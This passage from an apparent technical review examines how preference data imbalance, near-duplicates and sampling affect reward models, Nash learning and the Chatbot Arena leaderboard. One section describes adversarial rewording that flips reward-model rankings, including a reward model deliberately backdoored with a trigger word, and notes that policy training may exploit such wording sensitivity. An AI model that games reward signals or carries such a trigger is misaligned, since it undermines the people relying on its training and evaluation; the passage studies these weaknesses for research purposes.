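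Another solution, from Procaccia and colleagues, is to group similar responses into clusters and treat each cluster as one alternative. Each cluster then has many comparisons, but the result depends on how the developer defines the clusters.

The method can do little if each prompt has only two responses, because it can detect redundant responses to a prompt only when there are more. Treating each prompt-response pair as an alternative would reveal similar prompts, but the weights would then reduce the influence of common questions. A question that thousands of users ask could count about as much as an odd one that a single crowdworker invented.

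### Sharing weight within a radius

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes different weights. Its main application is benchmarks, where several similar tasks would otherwise count several times, but the method also works for responses. It places a ball of radius R around each response and divides the volume covered by the balls among the responses. Where balls overlap, their responses split the shared volume equally. A response's weight is its fraction of the total volume covered.

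With R = 0.25, the three corners of the square have a weight of 1/3 each. After a near-copy of (1, 1) is added at (0.9, 1), those two points have a weight of 0.193 each and the other two corners have 0.307 each. Under the weighting of Procaccia and colleagues, the weights of the same pair are 0.395 and 0.025.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise that kind of uneven split and the sudden jumps in weight. If (1, 1) had an exact copy, each would get a weight of 0.1875, but moving the copy slightly to the left would give it almost all of their combined weight. This hardly affects the rewards when data is plentiful, because the two responses have nearly the same win rates, but it could waste data when comparisons are limited. For example, if (1, 1) had 1,000 comparisons and its near-copy had five, the fit would rely mostly on the five.

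The equal split has a drawback. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no weighting can always treat symmetric responses alike, preserve the total weight of each group of near-duplicates, and give near-duplicates similar weights. If one response is far from two others that are close together, the distant one should get 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If two near-copies then replace one of the close pair and keep its total weight, they get 1/8 each while the other member of the pair keeps 1/4, even though all three are close together.

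Their method doesn't have the second property for responses less than 2R apart. If the balls around x and z overlap by three-quarters, adding an exact copy of x changes the balance of weight between x's group and z from 50:50 to 60:40. The robustness theorem would therefore not hold for a weighted MLE with these weights whenever the data contain distinct responses this close together.

On the other hand, they don't require a response space, and an isolated response never gets more than one ball's worth of votes. The developer has to choose the radius R instead, which is difficult with many features. With 1,500 features, the balls of two responses 0.1R apart overlap by only about 5%, so the responses share almost no weight. For the balls to overlap by 75%, R would have to be about 60 times the distance between the responses.

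Exact computation could involve as many as 2^m regions for m responses, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling. The number of sample points in their guarantee grows roughly with m² and doesn't depend on the number of features. With 100 responses, an error below 0.001 and 95% confidence, that number is about 41 billion per response. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer should usually be enough.

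### Weighting rare pairs more heavily

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard creates a different imbalance on purpose, showing some pairs of language models more often than others to get a reliable ranking from fewer votes. To compensate, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides each vote's loss by the probability of showing that pair, so a pair shown a tenth as often gets ten times the weight per vote. As the number of votes grows, the fit approaches the one that would result from showing every pair equally often, and the count form becomes the proportion form. The paper's standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold.

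*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies the same weights to Arena votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model.

Inverse-probability weighting gives noisy estimates when some pairs are very rare. In the example of three metaphors with 1,000, five and five comparisons, the 1,010 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 22 equally weighted ones, by a standard rule of thumb. Weighting also doesn't correct for near-duplicate models.

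Treating every alternative equally makes sense for a list of language models, but not for all possible texts, most of which are nonsense. For reward models, a developer could instead choose a target distribution t, such as the current model's distribution of responses, and weight each comparison by t(x)t(y)/(q(x)q(y)). This works only if q is positive wherever t is.

Each weighting amounts to a choice of opponents:

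| Weighting | Opponents in the resulting Borda score | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| None, count form | Drawn as in the data | Nothing |
| Chiang and colleagues | Every listed alternative equally often | The list |
| Procaccia and colleagues | The response nearest to a random point in S | Embedding, distance measure and S |
| Berriaud and Wattenhofer | A random response within R of a random point that the balls cover | Embedding, distance measure and R |

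Replacing each pair's win rate with the majority's choice doesn't remove the dependence on copies. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do this before fitting, and that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by majority. In the three-group population, a, b and c each beat one other, so they tie. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win and puts b first.

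### Training on win rates directly

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. Munos and colleagues then look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no other policy beats it more than half of the time.

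For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, this is a maximal lottery, a voting method that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965. If one response beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery splits the probability among several responses. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. For a, b and c this gives about 42%, 15% and 42%, with b lowest because the contest between a and c is the closest.

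The lottery changes gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people, each of whom has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent. When the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, maximising a Bradley-Terry reward puts all the probability on the first response, while the lottery gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30%. When the shares are 36%, 32% and 32%, the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to the second response, while the lottery shifts to 32%, 32% and 36%.

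With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the preference model learns each pair's true win rate, however often annotators saw that pair, so the sampling distribution has no effect on the lottery. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling distribution still matters when data is limited. In the 1,000-to-1 example, a lucky win could lead the preference model to predict that people prefer the pickpocket, and the lottery might then put all its probability on the pickpocket.

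Gölz and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries also have the lowest possible worst-case distortion when each person gives one anonymous comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with a KL penalty, this guarantee is relative to the best policy that stays as close to the reference model.

A method with a good worst case can still do worse than another method on a particular population. In the three-group example, the lottery's average reward is 2.30. The standard fit achieves a's average of 2.53 without the copy and b's average of 2.30 with it.

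### Copies in a maximal lottery

Adding an exact copy of c leaves the lottery's probabilities for a and b unchanged, and c and its copy share 42%. Halpern and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for approximate clones, however close they are.

Suppose c′ has the same win rates as c against a and b but beats c itself 50.1% of the time. The lottery then gives all 42% to c′ and nothing to c. The same happens however small the edge of c′ over c is, even at 0.0001%.

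This is less serious than it sounds, because c and c′ are nearly the same response and their combined probability is still 42%. If there was only one maximal lottery before the copy was added, the combined probability of a response and its copy approaches the response's original probability as the copy gets closer to it. A larger change requires an exact tie, where two different responses each win half of their comparisons with each other and any mixture of them is a maximal lottery. A near-copy of the first that narrowly beats both then takes all the probability, including what the second had.

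A KL penalty removes the jump. With a penalty of weight β, the equilibrium policy produces each response with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(w/β), where w is the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.001 between the win rates of c and c′ changes their odds by only about 10%. Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is always unique.

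"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also gives an algorithm, Nash-MD, that trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the reference model. The paper proves that the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T steps, but only in the idealised case where every response has its own adjustable probability, not for neural networks. For β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

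### Recording who gave each label

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each type of annotator. If the people within a type share one set of rewards, the Bradley-Terry model can hold for each type even though it fails for the population. With enough data, uneven sampling and copies then don't change each type's reward gaps, so they don't change the gaps in the average either. In the three-group example, averaging the three models ranks a first, b second and c third, with or without the copy.

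Shirali and colleagues suggest relabelling the preference data using such an average, after which any standard training method would work. The developer has to know each annotator's type, collect enough comparisons from every type, and train and store several models. The average still gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

Knowing only that two labels came from the same person helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose the river and the weaver each win half of their comparisons. Everyone may be indifferent, or half of the people may pick the river 99% of the time and the other half the weaver 99% of the time. One label per person can't distinguish these cases. But if we asked each person twice and got independent answers, indifferent people would repeat their choice 50% of the time and the others 98% of the time.

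Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the population's win rate as σ(average reward gap), which is wrong if the gap varies between people, because the logistic curve isn't straight. They add the next term of the approximation:

win rate ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap between people, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. They prove that no method that works by minimising an average loss can estimate V reliably from anonymous labels. With two labels per person, they train a model to predict how often the same person makes two given choices, and calculate V from that.

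For example, if half of the people pick the river 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the same person would pick it twice in 41% of cases. If everyone were indifferent, this would be 25%. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of people's individual win rates. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives V = 2.56. The true variance is 4.83, so the method detects the disagreement but underestimates it. The method also relies on the model's prediction for a repeated question, even though annotators may never have answered the same question twice.

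If one person of every type labels each pair, keeping only the pairs on which all the types agree recovers the average reward exactly. A type's gap is its reward for x minus its reward for y. The probability that everyone picks x is the product of σ(gap) over the types, and the probability that everyone picks y is the product of σ(−gap). The ratio of the first to the second is exp(sum of the gaps), so the log-odds of x among unanimous labels, divided by the number of types, equal the average gap.

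This distinguishes the two populations that Procaccia and colleagues used to prove that average rewards can't be recovered from anonymous data. Suppose one person from each half of the population labels each pair. If everyone prefers the river at odds of two to one, unanimous labels for the river outnumber those for the weaver by four to one. If one half prefers the river at 1,000 to one and the other prefers the weaver at about two to one, the ratio is about 500 to one. Halving the natural logarithms of these ratios gives the correct average reward gaps, 0.69 and 3.1.

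The method discards a lot of data. In the divided population, the two people agree on only a third of the pairs, and they agree on the weaver only about once in 1,500. With ten nearly indifferent types, all ten would agree on one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any loss that recovers the best policy and depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

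They tested the unanimity method on an 8-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with simulated labels from three types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. Some of the gain may come from using more labels, because the baseline used one label per pair, while for the unanimity method they repeatedly sampled labels from all three types until the labels agreed.

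Halpern and colleagues describe recent work on collecting more information from annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, and separately Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik, show that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the mix of types when rewards are weighted sums of known features. A developer could then optimise for goals other than the average, such as an outcome acceptable to every group. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtain a similar result by asking people to pick the best of three responses. Echenique and colleagues use the time people take to answer, which can indicate how strong a preference is and requires no extra questions.

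## What has been measured in preference data and trained models

Real preference data are clearly unbalanced, but there is much less evidence about how much this changes a trained model's rewards. The most direct test is a small synthetic experiment. Most other studies measure only part of the connection between imbalance and rewards, such as how often prompts repeat or how a reward model reacts to rewording, and the rest has to be inferred.

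### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested their theory on descriptions of Paris. For each comparison, they drew two topics at random from food, art and romance (sometimes the same topic twice) and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write a new description focused on each. They then prompted the same model to pick one of the two descriptions in the role of an annotator, specifying how much the annotator liked each topic.

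There were three types of annotator. The first, 40% of the population, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and very uninterested in food. The second, 30%, liked food most, then romance, and had no interest in art. The third, also 30%, liked art most, then food, and had no interest in romance. Most annotators therefore preferred romance to art, most preferred art to food, and most preferred food to romance, which is the same pattern as in the three-group population where one copy changed the winner.

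Both datasets had 1,000 comparisons. The second added a fourth topic, restaurants, which raised the share of descriptions about food or eating out from a third to a half. Procaccia and colleagues converted each description into a vector of 1,500 numbers, trained a small neural network to turn these vectors into rewards, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted fit, which gives less weight to descriptions with close neighbours, each topic's average reward was roughly the same on both datasets.

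The Borda score predicts the reversal. Suppose each simulated annotator always picks the topic it likes more and treats restaurants as food. The average win rates are then:

| Topic | Three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Art | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% |

Art beats food 70% of the time, but romance beats food only 40% of the time, so extra food descriptions help art relative to romance. On these assumptions, art overtakes romance once food makes up more than 40% of the descriptions.

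The reversal appeared in the experiment under conditions the theorem does not cover. Each description appeared in only one comparison, a network computed all the rewards from shared weights, and nothing forced the annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are large enough to rule out chance as the whole explanation. They are probably right, though not by a wide margin. With the win rates above, romance's expected lead of 3.3 points on the first dataset has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and art's lead of 5 points on the second has a standard error of about 3. If someone collected both datasets again, the full reversal would appear about six times in seven. Averaging over 20 runs reduces noise from training, but it reduces this sampling noise only if each run used new comparisons.

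The weighted fit's stability is not strong evidence by itself, because a network that had learned nothing would also give stable rewards. A second test, with a smaller response space, is more informative. The weighted fit ranked romance first on both datasets. This is a reasonable result, since 40% of annotators really like romance, compared with 30% for each of the other topics, and no other topic has fewer people who are very uninterested in it.

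The experiment used one prompt, one language model as both writer and annotator, and preferences chosen to form a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues say the result does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice. They also doubt that answers to a plain request to describe Paris would divide so sharply into topics.

### A survey question about electric cars

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in the opinions of real people. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next car, choosing one of four answers from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). They divided the respondents into Republicans and those leaning Republican (45%), Democrats and those leaning Democratic (48%), and people who chose neither or refused to say (7%).

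They then estimated a reward for each answer in each group by assuming that a group chooses an answer with probability proportional to exp(reward). For example, if 40% of a group chose D and 20% chose C, D would beat C in two-thirds of that group's comparisons under this model. Combining the groups gives a win rate for every pair of answers, which can be used to compute a Borda score for any sampling distribution.

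With even sampling, C had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. D had the highest average reward. When Shirali and colleagues moved 20 percentage points of sampling probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance of 0.2), a different answer had the highest Borda score.

A shift of 20 points is modest for language models, which can give the same idea in most of their responses to a prompt. Only the survey answers and party groups are measured. Respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so all the win rates depend on the assumed choice model. That model also treats disagreement within a group as noise. If half of a group firmly chose A and half firmly chose D, the model would describe every member as undecided between them, so finer groups might give different rewards.

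No one trained a reward model on these data either. The analysis shows that real opinions can be divided so that the Borda winner depends on sampling. Shirali and colleagues selected the question, so the analysis can't show how often this happens, although they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

### Whether near-identical responses get similar rewards

Robustness to approximate clones requires, among other things, that a response and its near-copy get similar rewards. Researchers can test this on a trained reward model by rewording responses and scoring them again.

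*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a severe test of this kind on 2,312 human-labelled pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness test set. For every pair that a reward model ranked correctly, the researchers found the five words or word fragments in each response that most affected the reward. They instructed GPT-4o to make small changes at those places while keeping the meaning, then scored the pair again. They repeated this for up to 15 rounds, stopping as soon as the order flipped.

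| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly at first | Share of these that rewording flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 63.8% | 37.8% |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Poisoned-Reward, 7 billion | 73.9% | 30.7% |

Other researchers had deliberately corrupted the last model so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences. The rewording test did not use the trigger.

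These figures come from a procedure that rewrote both responses, targeted the most sensitive words and made many attempts, so they don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase changes the ranking. When the two responses started with similar rewards, a small change was also enough to flip their order. This probably explains some of the flips, since the models with lower initial accuracy had more of them. Beaver's initial accuracy was barely better than chance, so many of its correct rankings must have been luck.

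Some rewordings also changed the tone. In one published example, a response to someone who drinks to feel better began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The reworded version opened with "Wow" and called alcohol the person's "go-to for unwinding". A human annotator might have scored this version lower too.

A worst-case test is still relevant to RLHF because training a policy is a search for responses with high rewards. If small changes in wording can raise a reward without improving the answer, training may find them. This is an inference, since the test didn't involve training a policy.

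The researchers also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them, by adding a learned correction based on the models' internal activations. The correction restored the right order in 20.5% to 65.3% of the test pairs that rewording had flipped, depending on the model. It restored the right order in at least 81% of the pairs flipped by stock phrases added to the end of a response, such as a warning that the response may be harmful.

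None of this shows how much the other rewards would change if someone added near-copies to the training data. A reward model could score paraphrases very differently because its network is too sensitive to wording, even if the training data had no near-duplicates. And a model that scored every paraphrase alike could still put art above romance after someone added restaurants to the data. Reweighting the alternatives would help with the added restaurants, but not necessarily with the sensitivity to wording.

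### What widely used preference datasets contain

UltraFeedback, a large public dataset with labels from GPT-4, started out fairly balanced between the models that wrote its responses. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's developers drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt, which produced 255,864 responses. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, each answered about 24% of the prompts.

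Many developers train on a less balanced version, UltraFeedback Binarized. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), this version pairs the highest-scored response to each prompt with a random one of the other three, so every top response enters the dataset but only a third of the others do. A model that always wrote the best of the four responses would appear three times as often as one that never did. The dataset keeps one of the six possible pairs for each prompt. Because the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the fitted rewards need not follow the Borda score.

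Human-labelled data can be just as sparse. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that one such dataset, MultiPref, has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses, just under two per prompt. Four annotators judged each pair, so most responses have four labels but were compared with only one other response. With so few responses per prompt, near-duplicates can affect the reward model only through the weights it shares across prompts.

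Combining datasets doesn't always add much variety. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) draws on several public sources, but 22,142 (89%) of the 24,806 pairs it sets aside for a final test come from UltraFeedback or its binarised version. The researchers also removed 2,245 test pairs whose prompts matched those in another part of the data when differences in capitalisation and spacing were ignored. Only 121 of those pairs shared a prompt with the training set, so the overlap would have had little direct effect on training.

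In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of several open datasets by task. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%. Datasets also differ in the kinds of claims that users make. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that these claims are mostly factual in Anthropic's data, while the Community Alignment dataset has more claims about moral questions, relationships and how users see themselves.

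Sometimes the imbalance is between chosen and rejected responses. *RM-R1* (2025), which introduces a reward model that reasons before it judges, reports an extreme case in a set of 80,000 comparisons from Skywork. In the comparisons from one source, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the chosen ones lacked. The chosen responses were also usually a single turn of conversation, while the rejected ones had several. A reward model could rank these pairs correctly by looking for the marker, without learning anything about quality. The paper leaves that source out of its training data.

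Members of the public often submit the same prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models over about five months. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by as much as 26.5% in one month. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. These figures count repeated prompts rather than repeated answers. The repetition gives common questions more weight in training, which a developer may well want.

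### What deduplication and rebalancing did

Measuring how much duplicates change the rewards requires training the same reward model with and without them, as Procaccia and colleagues did for Paris, because a count of duplicates doesn't show their effect. Djuhera and colleagues compared datasets on a larger scale, but they trained policies with DPO and measured benchmark performance, so their results provide little evidence about reward-model accuracy.

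UltraMix is a preference dataset selected from five existing ones. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but gave better results on the main benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show that removing near-duplicates caused the improvement, because UltraMix also leaves out poorly written prompts, less useful tasks, and pairs in which a separate reward model disagreed with the label.

Such disagreements were common. In four of the five datasets, the separate reward model preferred the chosen response in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the other pairs contain nearly identical responses, so their labels are close to arbitrary. Near-identical pairs can hardly explain all the disagreements, because they would have to make up 40% to 60% of all pairs if the reward model disagreed with half of their labels and no others. Wrong labels and errors by the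 reward model probably account for much of the disagreement.

The effect of a very lopsided dataset is easier to see. Code-Preference-Pairs contains nothing but programming. Here is what DPO on this dataset did to two models, which had 8 and 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 84.5% |
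| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 55.0% | 45.1% | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.4% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 70.5% |

Both models became much better at programming. Llama lost ten points on science questions and Qwen lost none, so how much scores drop in other subjects depends on the model as well as the data.

For less extreme mixtures, a task's share of the data is a poor predictor of performance on that task. Mathematics makes up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO, yet both models did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on TuluDPO. They did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school problems, after training on ORPO. The datasets also differ in size and quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shares.

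### Unequal sampling on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by a Bradley-Terry fit to users' votes, shows some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues combined sources covering 2 million votes and 243 models, and estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. In a smaller sample from early 2025, the most frequently shown model from each of these companies appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with up to 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Most of the researchers work at Cohere or its research lab, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

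In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators confirmed that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. They disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data and put the figure at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with public weights whose training data or code may not be public. Together that is 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

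As with reward models, unequal sampling biases the Bradley-Terry scores of language models in the long run only if no single set of scores fits every pair, for example because some models are better at code and others at conversation. Otherwise it only makes some scores less precise than others. Singh and colleagues make the broader claim that the Bradley-Terry model assumes unbiased sampling.

Retiring models can cause problems when the mix of prompts changes, because a model that left early has a score based mostly on the older mix. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

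A simulation with four models and two kinds of task tested what happens when a model is removed while the mix of tasks changes. One model, B, beat another, D, in 90% of comparisons on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first thousand comparisons were mostly on the first task, and the next thousand shifted towards the second. When D was removed halfway through, the final ranking of the four models differed from the ranking when all of them stayed. The two tasks correspond to groups of annotators who disagree. Giving rare pairs more weight wouldn't solve the problem, because D has no comparisons from the second half to reweight.

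A second simulation used seven models whose results followed Bradley-Terry exactly. When only some pairs could be compared, the fit put the four weakest models in the wrong order. These errors came from too little information linking some of the models, not from disagreement. Singh and colleagues warn that retirements could split the Arena's own data into unconnected groups, but the simulation doesn't show that this has happened.

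Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta on the Arena before one release, and argue that a company can privately test many versions and publish only the highest score. To try this, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but choosing the best of several noisy scores still gives an inflated result. Choosing the highest reward among many rarely compared responses has the same effect, because it favours responses whose estimated rewards are too high by chance.

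The size of the inflation depends on the number of votes. With intervals as wide as in that experiment, the better of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 would score a little over 20 points too high. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which then shrinks as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of direct comparisons. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives much larger gains, reported as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary.

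Unequal sampling, model retirements and changing prompts have all been measured, and the Arena's operators agree that they show the best models more often. The effect of retirements on the real ranking is inferred from simulations with invented win rates. Singh and colleagues couldn't check it against the complete voting record, because the Arena filters the data it publishes and leaves out votes on private models.
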